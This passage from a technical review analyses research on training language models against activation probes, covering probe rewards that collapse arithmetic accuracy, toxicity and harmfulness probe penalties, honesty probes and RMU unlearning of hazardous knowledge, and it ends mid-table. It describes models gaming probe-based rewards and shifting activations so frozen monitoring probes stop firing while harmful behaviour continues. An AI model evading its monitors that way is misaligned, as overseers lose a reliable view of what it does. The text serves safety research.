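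The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The style counts compare the final model with the checker-trained model, but this run started from the fine-tuned one. Some of the difference may therefore have existed before the run. The team also didn't rewrite replies in a neutral style to see whether the probe's score dropped. They suggest fitting a probe on such rewrites as a remedy, which would also be a good test of the explanation.

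The other run is harder to explain. Yeung and Ramaswamy report that its model learned to ramble, giving many answers in one reply. But the probe reads an activation that the model computes before writing its first answer, so the extra answers cannot have raised the score. Something in the reasoning must have raised it, but the style counts do not cover this run.

Other internal signals fail in a similar way when they become the reward. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, rewarded Qwen3-1.7B for giving the answer that most of its own attempts agreed on. At first this worked as well as training on the true answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They tried five such rewards and tuned each one, but nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. The most stable setting lasted about 1,000 steps. The type of failure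 depended on how the reward was calculated. Rewarding a reply's total probability produced very short replies, because each extra token lowers that probability, while rewarding low average uncertainty produced repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

### Steering along the probe's direction

Training on the probe's score might also have changed what the probe's direction does inside the model. To test this, Yeung and Ramaswamy added a vector along that direction to the activation at the marker, let the model finish its reply, and compared its accuracy with its accuracy when they added a random vector of the same length. They ran the test on the checker-trained model before and after further training with the probe reward.

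They included a control direction to see whether any change was specific to the rewarded direction. The control came from a probe fitted at words that express confidence, such as "perfect". It also predicted correctness, with an AUROC of 0.70, but was almost at right angles to the rewarded direction. The table shows accuracy when the added vector was as long as the average activation.

| Model | Direction tested | No steering | Tested direction | Random direction |
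|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the probe reward | Probe | 57.7% | 59.8% | 57.7% |
| After the probe reward | Probe | 23.7% | 25.3% | 17.0% |
| After the probe reward | Control | 27.8% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Before training with the probe reward, the probe's direction did no better than a random one at any of three strengths, with differences between −7 and +2 points. After training, it beat the random direction by 8 points at the strength shown, while the control direction did not. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that training turned a direction that only predicted correctness into one that partly controls it.

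That conclusion is too strong for the data. Each figure comes from about 100 replies, so the 8-point difference amounts to about eight replies and has a standard error of roughly 6 points. Most of the difference comes from the random direction doing badly, since steering along the probe's direction gained less than 2 points over not steering. In the control test, a random vector of the same length gave 25.8% on the same model, and compared with that figure the probe's direction would have had no advantage. At double the strength, the probe's direction did 5 points worse than a random one. The collapse in accuracy is much better established than this change inside the model.

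### Designs that keep the checker

Yeung and Ramaswamy also tried two ways of using the probe during training without removing the checker. Both started from the fine-tuned model and ran for 100 steps. One multiplied the two scores:

r = checker × probe

A wrong answer can then earn a reward of at most 0.1, however high its probe score. First-answer accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% for the checker-trained model in the same evaluation. Some pressure on style remains, because the model can still earn more by writing correct answers in a style that the probe scores higher.

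In the other design, the model wrote eight attempts at each problem, and training used only the four that the probe scored highest. The checker still supplied the reward. First-answer accuracy was 59.8%. Neither this gain nor the gain from multiplying was statistically significant when the team counted one reply per problem, so the results suggest only that neither design measurably harmed accuracy.

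Selection halved the average number of answers per reply, from 1.83 to 0.91, which Yeung and Ramaswamy describe as learning to commit early. But an average of 0.91 means that at least 9% of replies contained no answer. *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) used a related filter, with a probe that read a separate frozen model. Accuracy held or rose on three of four tasks but fell from 28 to 24 correct out of 131 on the fourth, a programming test.

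A third possibility is to use the probe only as a baseline, which is a number subtracted from the reward to make the updates less noisy. If a problem is easy, a correct answer says little about how good the attempt was, and a baseline that predicts a high reward shrinks the update accordingly. Subtracting a baseline b adds this term to the average gradient:

−E[b·∇log π(text)] = −b·∇Σπ(text) = −b·∇1 = 0

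The sum covers every text the model could write, and those probabilities always add up to 1. The baseline therefore changes how noisy the updates are but not their average direction. This holds only if b doesn't depend on the attempt it is subtracted from, so Yeung and Ramaswamy proposed averaging the probe's scores for the other attempts at the same problem. They wrote the code but did not run the experiment.

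Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, tested a closely related design. Their model wrote two attempts at each problem. A linear probe used the activations behind one attempt, and measures of the model's uncertainty, to supply the baseline for the other. The researchers kept refitting the probe as the model changed, and programs that check the answers provided the reward. Qwen3-4B averaged 58.1 over 17 benchmarks with this method, compared with 56.8 for DAPO, a strong existing method that needs no probe. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model averaged 49.9, compared with 48.0.

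Two of those benchmarks covered kinds of task absent from training. Qwen3-4B's score on LiveBench, a broad test, rose from 39.6 before training to 45.4. Its score for following instructions fell from 83.2 to 81.7, while DAPO's fell further, to 79.3. The independence condition seems to matter in practice. When the probe read the same attempt that its baseline was subtracted from, the average on maths tests was 40.7, compared with 50.1 for the full method. However, the same-attempt version also used one attempt per problem, while the full method used two.

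Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that a probe is safer when the model has less "gradient access" to it. The phrase is misleading, since none of their designs passed a gradient through the probe. Multiplying puts the probe's score into the reward, as the failed runs did. The clearest difference is that, with multiplying, the checker still determined whether an answer counted as correct.

However, removing the checker does not always cause a collapse. In *Silence the Judge*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3 models for producing final activations close to the centre of those from a group of attempts at the same problem. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 82.3% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, without a checker in training, compared with 79.9% with a rule-based checker. The method recomputes the centre for every group, so it has no frozen probe that the model could drift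 away from. But like the majority vote that eventually failed for He and colleagues, it rewards agreement between attempts, so longer training might end the same way. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) also used probes as the reward, but read them from the frozen original model, and standard benchmark scores held up.

### How much carries over to penalties

The Countdown result is strong evidence that a nearly perfect probe can become useless as a measure of success within 100 steps. It is weaker evidence about activation penalties, which developers normally add to a task reward that stays in place. Suppose the reward is r − λ·p, where r is the checker's score and p is the output of a probe for something unwanted. A correct answer with p = 0.99 gets 1 − 0.99λ, and a wrong but readable answer with p = 0 gets 0.1. The wrong answer gets a higher reward only if λ is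 above about 0.91, so at a lower λ the reward would still have favoured correct arithmetic. The two failed runs had no task reward, so they resemble a penalty with an extremely large λ.

The damage was also to the trained skill itself. Yeung and Ramaswamy did not measure general capabilities, so it is unknown whether the collapsed models also lost knowledge or fluency. They also did not report a retrained probe for those models, which would have shown whether correctness could still be read from the activations. The evidence comes from one model of half a billion parameters, one type of puzzle and one run from each starting point. The two runs and their evaluations cost about $185, so repeating them with several values of λ and a few general benchmarks would be cheap.

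## Toxicity and harmfulness probes in the fine-tuning loss

The failed Countdown runs used a probe alone. Wehner and Fritz combined their probe penalty with an ordinary training loss and saw no damage to general capabilities. But the penalty barely reduced toxicity, and the two results probably have the same cause. Experiments that kept refitting the probe as the model changed had a far larger effect on behaviour, but also had some drawbacks.

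### A penalty that changed very little

Wehner and Fritz considered a developer who might want a model to learn the information in an unfiltered scrape of social media without becoming more toxic. They trained Gemma-3-1B for one pass over 10,000 toxic comments from Civil Comments, a dataset of comments from online discussions. They chose a version of the model without alignment training because the instruction-tuned version hardly ever wrote toxic replies. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The loss was the usual next-token loss plus the output of a frozen probe at layer 20, with λ = 1.

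The model replied to 100 toxic comments that it had not trained on, and a text classifier labelled the replies. The share of toxic replies was 22% before training, 38% after ordinary fine-tuning and 35% after fine-tuning with the penalty. Using ten probes in turn instead of one also gave 35%.

| Penalty | Toxic replies | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, retrained probes | Perplexity, toxic comments | Perplexity, Wikipedia |
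|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 | 33.3 | 34.2 |
| One probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 | 33.4 | 33.9 |
| Ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 | 33.6 | 34.0 |

The training probes are the ones used in the loss. Wehner and Fritz fitted the held-out probes to the original model on different data and did not use them in training. The penalty made the training probes slightly less accurate, but the retrained probes were about as accurate as they were without it. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was, if anything, slightly lower with the penalty.

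The fall from 38% to 35% is only three replies in a hundred. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the textbook standard error for a share θ measured on N prompts:

SE = √(θ(1 − θ)/N)

The standard error is about 5 points for each of these shares, and about 7 points for the difference between them if the two sets of replies are treated as independent. The 95% confidence interval for the difference therefore runs from a 16-point reduction to a 10-point increase. Even that range may be too narrow, because Bowyer and colleagues found that in simulated tests with 100 questions, such intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt might narrow the range, but Wehner and Fritz give only the totals. They also trained each version with only one random seed and describe the results as noisy.

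A stronger penalty did not help. In a separate sweep with ten probes, Wehner and Fritz tried λ at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and combined the probes in three ways: averaging them, picking one at random for each batch, or using them in a fixed order. The share of toxic replies in the twelve runs ranged from 32% to 42%, compared with 40% for a run without a penalty. Averaged over the three ways of combining probes, it was 37%, 39%, 37% and 37% as λ rose. The fixed order looked best, with 37%, 36%, 32% and 34%, so Wehner and Fritz adopted it for their main experiment. But results from 100 prompts are noisy, and the best of three noisy results tends to overstate how good that option is. The fixed order at λ = 1 gave 37% in the sweep and 35% in the main experiment, so apparently identical settings differed by nearly as much as the penalty's effect. Wehner and Fritz measured only toxicity in the sweep,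 so it is unclear whether λ = 1,000 damaged the model.

The effect was weak partly because the two parts of the loss conflicted. The next-token loss rewarded the model for predicting toxic comments, and a model predicts an abusive comment better if it represents the abuse internally. Removing that information would have raised the next-token loss much more than changing how the information appeared to one particular probe. The perplexity on toxic comments fits this explanation, since the penalised models learned to predict them almost as well as the unpenalised one.

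The form of the penalty probably made this worse. The probe did not score each token separately. It scored the average activation over all n tokens in a training batch, so the gradient for any single activation hᵢ was

λ·p(1 − p)·w/n

This expression doesn't depend on i, so the penalty pushed the activation for a harmless "the" in the same direction and exactly as hard as the activation for an insult. Shifting every activation by the same amount is an easy way to satisfy such a penalty, which fits Wehner and Fritz's suspicion that the scores fell without changing order.

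Wikipedia perplexity also could not have ruled out damage to particular skills. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) compared this measure with performance on financial tasks for a model compressed by various methods. Perplexity ranked the compressed models correctly for classification tasks but incorrectly for questions that required calculation. One method kept much of the model's classification ability while its numerical answers largely collapsed, a difference that a single perplexity figure cannot show. Wehner and Fritz ran no test that would have detected a similar loss in their models, though nothing suggests one occurred.

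### Letting the probe choose the examples

Wehner and Fritz reduced toxicity more clearly with preference training (DPO), where they used the probe only to pick a more toxic and a less toxic reply from five replies to each prompt. For comparison, they trained another model on pairs picked using the text classifier. All three runs started from a model whose replies were toxic 23% of the time.

| Pairs chosen by | Toxic replies | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, retrained probes | Perplexity, toxic comments | Perplexity, Wikipedia |
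|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 | 41.8 | 37.2 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 | 41.4 | 37.0 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 41.4 | 36.9 |

Perplexity on toxic comments rose from 39 to about 41 in every run, so preference training caused the increase, not the probe. The text classifier's lead in reducing toxicity is three or four replies in a hundred, which could be chance. It also had an unfair advantage, because the same classifier picked its training pairs and graded the final replies.

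More surprisingly, the probes survived best in the models they had helped to train. Wehner and Fritz hypothesise that preference training requires the model to distinguish the chosen reply from the rejected one. If the two replies differ mainly in their probe scores, the model benefits from keeping the features behind those scores. A text classifier may pick pairs that differ in other ways, so keeping those features would help the model less.

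This is possible, but the model receives only text in both cases, and the classifier's pairs also require the model to distinguish toxic replies from harmless ones. The way Wehner and Fritz measured AUROC offers another explanation. They used the text classifier's labels to decide which replies were toxic. Training against that classifier removes the replies it scores as most clearly toxic, so those it still labels toxic may be borderline cases that are hard for any probe to detect. Only about one reply in nine was still toxic, which also makes the AUROC less certain. Labelling the replies with a second classifier would help separate the two explanations.

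No gradient passed through the probe in these runs, so they don't show that an activation penalty is safe. But they make it less likely that a poor probe explains the weak result of the first experiment. The same kind of probe could identify less toxic replies well enough to train on, so it had evidently learned something about toxicity.

### Retraining the probe as the model changes

If a model can satisfy a frozen probe by shifting its activations, a developer can refit the probe after each shift. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) compares frozen probes with refitted ones. Frozen probes preserved usefulness but left most answers harmful, while refitting them cut harmful answers substantially and modestly reduced usefulness. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon, Panfilov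 and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same project, so the two papers should not count as independent confirmation.

Libon and colleagues started with two models that readily answered harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, an early chat model, and Llama 3 8B Instruct with the activation direction that produces refusals removed. Training lasted at most 50 steps. At each step the model wrote replies to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and a probe at layer 19 scored every token in the replies. The penalty was a hinge loss, and they added a KL penalty computed on ordinary instructions and answers.

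The team kept the probe frozen in some runs and retrained it throughout the others, either continuing from its previous weights or starting from scratch each time. The table shows the results for a single linear probe. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much usable help the replies give with harmful requests. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

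| Model | Probe during training | Harmfulness | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Before training | 0.73 | 56% | 39% | 45% |
| Mistral | Frozen | 0.61 | 54% | 44% | 45% |
| Mistral | Retrained from previous weights | 0.06 | 53% | 43% | 39% |
| Mistral | Retrained from scratch | 0.09 | 54% | 38% | 43% |
| Llama | Before training | 0.76 | 61% | 50% | 58% |
| Llama | Frozen | 0.53 | 60% | 54% | 52% |
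| Llama | Retrained from previous weights | 0.22 | 62% | 50% | 51% |
| Llama | Retrained from scratch | 0.10 | 61% | 50% | 49% |

They also tried a detector that combines 16 probes and flags a token if any one of them fires. When they retrained it from its previous weights, harmfulness fell to 0.01 on Mistral and 0.05 on Llama. With a frozen version, it was 0.67 and 0.63, so retraining mattered more than the type of detector. Cross-entropy, a standard classifier loss, gave nearly the same trade-off between harmfulness and capability as the hinge loss. Both losses keep pushing hard on activations that the probe confidently flags, whereas the push from Wehner and Fritz's penalty almost disappears there.

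With a frozen probe, the probe loss fell to zero while the model kept giving harmful answers. Libon and colleagues plotted the activations and found the shift that Wehner and Fritz had only suspected. The activations for harmful and harmless replies had moved together to the harmless side of the probe's boundary, but were still as easy to tell apart as before.

A shared shift also helps explain why frozen probes do so little damage. Adding the same vector to every activation leaves the differences between activations unchanged, so later layers only have to adjust to a constant offset. Very little of the information the model uses has changed, so it keeps its other abilities as well as its harmful behaviour.

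When the team retrained the probe, its direction turned by up to about 90 degrees during training, so the penalty acted on many directions. Harmfulness still remained easy to detect with a new linear probe. For Mistral, the new probe's AUROC was 0.88 before training and 0.87 or 0.88 after training against a retrained linear probe. For Llama, the AUROC rose from 0.89 to 0.90. The lowest figure in any run was 0.84, on Mistral with the 16-probe detector. These figures come from the best-performing layer, and harmfulness did become harder to detect at some later layers when the team retrained the detector from scratch.

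To judge how a penalty affects probes, we need to know how fine-tuning without one affects them. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fitted harmfulness probes to eight chat models, then applied the same frozen probes to 138 versions of those models fine-tuned on harmless data, such as maths problems and everyday instructions. A probe at the last token of the user's request worked as well on every fine-tuned version as on the original model.

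At the last token before the model's answer, the probe still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.98. But among the versions that now complied with many more harmful requests, the original threshold typically missed 39% of the harmful requests. So if an old threshold fails, that alone is not enough to blame a penalty. How the activations move may be more informative. In Cao and colleagues' models, the scores of harmful requests drifted towards the harmless side while those of harmless requests stayed in place. Under Libon and colleagues' frozen probe, both sets of scores moved. The comparison is loose, because one study applied its probe to the prompt and the other to the reply.

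### Where the cost appears

The small changes in MMLU and GSM8K are partly due to how Libon and colleagues chose which models to report. They tested each model after every training step and, from each run, selected the least harmful version that kept at least 95% of the original average across the three capability tests. They stopped a run once this average fell below 80% of the original. Their table therefore shows how much harmfulness a developer can remove while losing at most 5% of the average score, but not how far capabilities would fall if training continued.

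The tests were also short, with 285 questions for MMLU and 100 each for GSM8K and IFEval. On 100 prompts, the 6-point fall in Mistral's IFEval score is within one standard error. The evidence looks stronger for Llama, because all six penalised versions, including those trained against the 16-probe detector, lost between 4 and 9 points on IFEval, but these losses are all measured from the same starting score of 58%. That score may have been high by chance, since the original Llama, with its refusals intact, scored 52%, and two versions that the team trained with DPO and no probe scored 53% and 54%. If the loss is real, it is about as large as the loss from ordinary preference training.

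The replies to harmful requests changed much more visibly. Libon and colleagues used another model to sort these replies into categories. When the detectors were retrained from their previous weights, outright refusals made up at most 1% of replies in the selected versions. Some replies reinterpreted the request as something innocent, such as answering a question about making a bomb with a harmless recipe. Others looked like compliance but contained nothing usable. A large share, especially from Mistral, were broken text. Asked to write fake customer reviews, one model announced a strategy and then counted upwards from 1. Asked for help driving someone to suicide, another called it a wonderful topic and then listed ways to support a person in distress. Such replies can get a low harmfulness score, but no developer would want to release a model that writes them.

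This happened because the probe loss only penalises certain activations. It contains no examples of good answers, and these models had little tendency to refuse, so training produced whatever replies the probe scored as harmless. The broken text appeared on the prompts the penalty targeted. Capability tests do not include these prompts, so a model can keep its MMLU score even when its replies to them are broken.

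The researchers also tested the models on 250 safe prompts, many of which sound dangerous. The penalised models refused at most 6% of them, compared with 1% or 2% before training. They did far better than the model in Fel and colleagues' experiment that answered only 67% of such prompts. But the grading counted only full and partial refusals. These models seldom refuse outright even when a request is harmful, so the count may miss safe questions that they answered evasively or off topic.

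The approach worked better against dishonesty. Libon and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, using probes at 16 layers and training for 30 steps. To measure honesty, they asked the model a plain question and then checked whether it contradicted its own answer under pressure. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with a single retrained probe and to 75% with the best detector, while capability scores stayed near their original level. The replies remained coherent and on topic. When asked for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers, while a trained version objected that the animal was real.

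A likely reason for the difference is that Qwen already gave the honest answer whenever nobody applied pressure, so the penalty only had to make one established kind of reply more common than another. The two models in the harmfulness experiments had no equally established alternative to compliance.

Training the model directly on refusals may therefore help. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained chat models with a loss on two directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. The loss rewarded strong activations along both directions on harmful requests and penalised them on harmless ones. The team recalculated the directions as the model changed, and also trained it on explicit refusals to harmful requests. The attack success rate fell by more than three quarters on both main models, and the team reports no loss of general capability and fewer refusals of harmless requests.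 The method differs from Libon and colleagues' in several ways, so the result can't be credited to the refusal examples alone.

Each of these methods also included a loss term to keep the model's language stable. Wehner and Fritz used the next-token loss, and the other two teams used a KL penalty. Chua and colleagues gave the KL penalty the largest weight in their loss because they consider capability the property that fine-tuning most easily damages. *Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique*, an account of a small learning project, describes training Llama 3.1 8B through a frozen probe to make its deception easier to detect. This is the opposite aim from a penalty, but it uses the same kind of gradient. In early runs without a KL penalty, the model "very quickly lost the ability to produce coherent text". The account includes no measurements, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that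 the terms accompanying the probe did much to keep side effects mild in the other work.

These results may also reflect how small the change to the model was. Libon and colleagues fine-tuned four of their Llama versions trained against retrained detectors on 400 ordinary conversations with no harmful content. Harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83 in one version and from 0.08 to 0.91 in another, and the other two also lost their safety. The same fine-tuning raised the harmfulness of the original Llama 3 8B Instruct only from 0.11 to 0.12. The team suggests, but did not test, that further training easily overrides the small LoRA update that had made the models safer. If that is right, the penalty had left most of the harmful ability in place, and such a small change would also have been unlikely to disturb anything else.

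## Unlearning hazardous knowledge by disrupting activations

The probe penalties in the last section changed how a model answered harmful requests, but probably left most of its ability to comply intact. Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself, so that the model can't help with a weapon even if someone gets past its refusals. The best-known method disrupts the model's activations whenever the model reads about the dangerous subject. When it appeared in 2024, it barely lowered scores on broad tests, but the models also lost their knowledge of basic virology and much of what they knew about computer security. Research from November 2026 suggests that most unlearning methods hide dangerous knowledge without removing it, so a developer may accept these losses for little benefit.

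### The two terms of the loss

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of hazardous knowledge and a method for unlearning it. The test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous facts, because publishing the facts themselves would help attackers. A developer wants a low score, ideally the 25% that guessing would give.

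The method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), fine-tunes a finished model to minimise a loss with two terms:

L = L_forget + α·L_retain

L_forget = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t of a hazardous text

L_retain = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the tokens t of an ordinary text

Here h(t) is the activation at one chosen layer of the model in training, and h₀(t) is the activation at the same layer of a frozen copy of the original model, for the same token. The vector u is a random unit vector that stays fixed throughout training, and c sets the length of the target. The number α sets the weight of the retain loss. Unlike raising λ in the earlier formulas, raising α reduces the relative weight of the penalty on hazardous text.

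For the chat model Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues applied the loss at layer 7. Each training step runs the model on a hazardous passage, such as part of a biology paper, and averages the squared distance between its activations and c·u. It then runs the model and the frozen copy on a passage from Wikipedia and averages the squared distance between their activations. The total loss is the first average plus α times the second, and the optimiser adjusts some of the weights in layers 5, 6 and 7 to lower it. The hazardous passages alternate between biology and hacking, with the hacking passages taken from GitHub. The loss doesn't depend on the model's answers, so the model isn't trained to give a particular wrong answer or a refusal.

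A two-dimensional example shows how the forget and retain losses conflict. Suppose the target c·u is (6, 8) and a hazardous token's activation is (1, −2). The forget loss is the squared distance between them, 125. The retain loss starts at zero because the model and its copy are identical. An update then moves the hazardous activation a tenth of the way to the target, to (1.5, −1), and the forget loss falls to about 101. If the same update moves a Wikipedia token's activation from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1.2), the retain loss is only 0.05. But Li and colleagues set the retain loss's weight, α, to 1,200 for Zephyr, so this adds 60 and the total loss rises from 125 to about 161. Later updates will mostly reverse the change to the Wikipedia token's activation.

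The model therefore can't satisfy this loss with the uniform shift that Libon and colleagues saw under frozen probes. Training has to find features that are common in hazardous text and rare in ordinary text, then move the activations only where those features appear. A rough calculation shows how much protection the retain loss gives to text that shares such a feature. Suppose every activation with the feature moves the same fraction s of the distance D to the target, and a share q of the ordinary tokens have the feature. The loss is then

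(1 − s)²D² + α·q·s²D²

which is lowest at s = 1/(1 + αq). If every ordinary token has the feature, an α of 1,200 holds the movement to less than a thousandth of the distance. If only one ordinary token in 100,000 has it, the activations move about 99% of the way. The retain loss protects a subject only to the extent that the retain text covers it, and general Wikipedia articles contain very little virology.

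The first version of the method, called CUT, pushed activations in a direction meant to resemble a novice's knowledge. Li and colleagues later found that the gain came from making the activation vectors longer and that the direction didn't matter, so they switched to a random one. Later layers have trouble processing such long vectors. This is the damage through unfamiliar activations described earlier, but here the developer causes it on purpose. *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, describes the aim as scrambling the activations on hazardous data and leaving all others unchanged.

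### The scores in 2024

Li and colleagues used RMU to remove biosecurity and cybersecurity knowledge from three open models that were among the best of their sizes at the time and are now long out of date. The table shows the models' scores before and after. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades a model's written replies in short conversations on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Model | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
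|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

Scores on the hazardous questions fell most of the way to chance, while MMLU lost one or two points and the written answers were nearly as good as before. The three alternatives that the team tried on Zephyr did far worse, leaving MMLU between 40.7% and 51.2% and removing less biosecurity knowledge. One of them, SCRUB, which trains on the model's output probabilities, left MMLU at 51.2% but cut the MT-Bench score to 1.43, so the model could still answer many multiple-choice questions correctly but could hardly hold a conversation. The comparison may be unfair to the alternatives, since two of them came from image classification and the team adapted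 and tuned them itself. Even so, disrupting activations did less general damage than the other methods available then.

RMU also generalised beyond its training text. The team trained on documents related to the WMDP questions, but never on the questions. On 122 biosecurity questions they had considered too sensitive to publish, Zephyr's accuracy was similar to its accuracy on the public ones, both before and after RMU. Developers want unlearning to generalise this way, but this breadth is also the likely source of the side effects, because the loss does not specify where the dangerous part of a subject ends.

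### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

MMLU includes some subjects that are closely related to the removed knowledge but that a model should still know. Its virology and computer security questions are introductory, and Li and colleagues considered knowledge at that level worth preserving.

| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 52.4% → 25.9% | 57.2% → 22.3% | 50.0% → 34.3% |
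| Computer security | 65.0% → 45.0% | 84.0% → 46.0% | 80.0% → 58.0% |
| College biology | 68.1% → 63.2% | 88.9% → 84.0% | 82.6% → 81.3% |
| College computer science | 50.0% → 49.0% | 63.0% → 57.0% | 64.0% → 67.0% |

Two of the three models fell to chance-level accuracy on introductory virology, scoring lower there than on the hazardous biosecurity questions. Accuracy in computer security fell somewhat less, but Yi still lost nearly two thirds of its above-chance accuracy there. The models kept most of their accuracy in college biology and computer science, which are less closely related to the hazardous material.

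The damage depended on a question's subject rather than on how hazardous the question was. The team did not train the models to forget chemistry, and Zephyr scored 45.8% on the chemical weapons questions both before and after unlearning. Yi lost about 3 points and Mixtral lost half a point. A model could therefore fail a basic question about how viruses reproduce while still answering hazardous questions about chemistry. This fits the earlier explanation that related concepts overlap inside the model.

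The MMLU average hides this damage because the affected subjects are small. Virology has 166 of MMLU's 14,042 questions and computer security has 100, which together make up 1.9% of the test. Zephyr lost 44 correct answers in virology and 20 in computer security, which lowered the average by only 0.46 points. Even if the model had been reduced to guessing in both subjects, the average would have fallen by only 0.6 points as a result. Because an average mostly measures widespread damage, a developer who wants to find concentrated damage has to choose the subjects closest to the removed one in advance and report their scores separately.

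MT-Bench has the same weakness, because general conversation seldom involves virology. The multiple-choice scores also don't measure what the model would write to a user. Li and colleagues published two examples in which the unlearned Yi model responded to hazardous prompts with strings of repeated fragments, after an attack meant to force an answer. If ordinary virology questions cause the same disruption, a student would get similar nonsense, which is less useful than a refusal with an explanation.

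The team repeated the experiment with harmless school and university subjects, chosen because they were fairly separate from the rest of MMLU. Each row in the table describes a separate Zephyr model that unlearned one subject.

| Removed subject | Score on removed subject | Score on neighbouring subject | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8% → 27.0% | Mathematics: 34.6% → 29.2% | 58.6% → 57.1% |
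| Law | 56.7% → 27.8% | Jurisprudence: 71.3% → 37.0% | 58.6% → 54.5% |
| Economics | 60.2% → 27.3% | Econometrics: 45.6% → 41.2% | 58.6% → 55.0% |

Jurisprudence, the theory of law, fell by 34 points, more than law itself. Unlearning economics also damaged other subjects, although econometrics lost only 4 points (five questions out of 114). The two unlearned economics subjects make up about 4.5% of MMLU, so their 33-point fall explains only about 1.5 of the 3.6 points that the average lost. The other 2 points must have come from subjects the team did not single out. Testing only one neighbouring subject is therefore risky, because it can miss damage elsewhere.

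Adding ordinary virology and computer security to the retain text could help, but it could also lead the model to relearn the hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues collected ordinary biology papers and computing texts for this purpose, but found that RMU worked better when the retain text was unlike the hazardous text. They used Wikipedia instead and released the subject-specific collections for others to try. The trade-off looks hard to avoid because, in the calculation above, raising q protects every text with the shared feature, including the hazardous text.

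They also suggested that a company could serve the unlearned model to the public and give the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, so that fewer people experience the side effects. The company would have to check who its customers are and what they want the model for, and a student or a small hospital's IT department might not qualify.

RMU remains a standard point of comparison. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that a newer method, UUE, reached lower WMDP scores than RMU on two small models and slightly higher MMLU accuracy. The small gain in average accuracy could come from almost any part of the test, so it doesn't show whether the models kept their knowledge of basic virology and computer security, which matters more than the average.

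### Harmless questions with a word from the removed subject

The damage can also reach questions outside the neighbouring subjects. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) found that RMU and its variants make models less robust. A single token from the removed subject in an otherwise harmless question was enough to make the models misbehave, even though nobody had intended it to. For example, a question about the history of vaccination that names a dangerous virus could be affected.

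The paper compares this to a backdoor, with ordinary vocabulary as the trigger and the disruption that RMU trained into the model as the hidden behaviour. It is unsurprising that vocabulary became the trigger, because minimising the loss requires a feature that separates hazardous passages from Wikipedia articles, and technical vocabulary is much easier to detect than dangerous intent. Later layers also combine information from different tokens, so one disrupted activation can affect how the model processes the whole question.

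*Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* proposes a remedy called Random Noise Augmentation, which developers can combine with any of these methods. A simple check for the problem would be to ask the same harmless questions with and without a word from the removed subject and compare the answers. Average scores on ordinary benchmarks would hardly reflect the problem, because few of their questions outside the neighbouring subjects contain such words.

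### Comparison with removing the data

A developer can also leave the dangerous material out of the training data, which does not change a finished model's activations. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, compared this with RMU and their own method. They trained language models from scratch with between 113 million and 1.03 billion parameters, and used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the training text. They then applied RMU to the filtered models.

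Their own method, also called DETER, suppresses medical knowledge during the original training. After every 50 ordinary steps, it takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting the next token of a medical document. This step penalises the model's output probabilities, and the six alternative losses they tried also act on its outputs. The method therefore doesn't use an activation penalty, although the paper's RMU runs do.

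Glarou and Jaggi measured each model's loss on test questions, which is higher when the model gives the correct answers a lower probability, and compared it with the loss of a model trained on everything. Biology was the subject closest to medicine, and the developer would want the model to retain it. The first three columns of figures give the added loss on biology questions. The last two give the biology loss that each method added on top of filtering, divided by the medical loss it added, so a lower number means the damage was more limited to medicine.

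| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering and RMU | Filtering and DETER | Biology loss per unit of medical loss, RMU | Biology loss per unit of medical loss, DETER |
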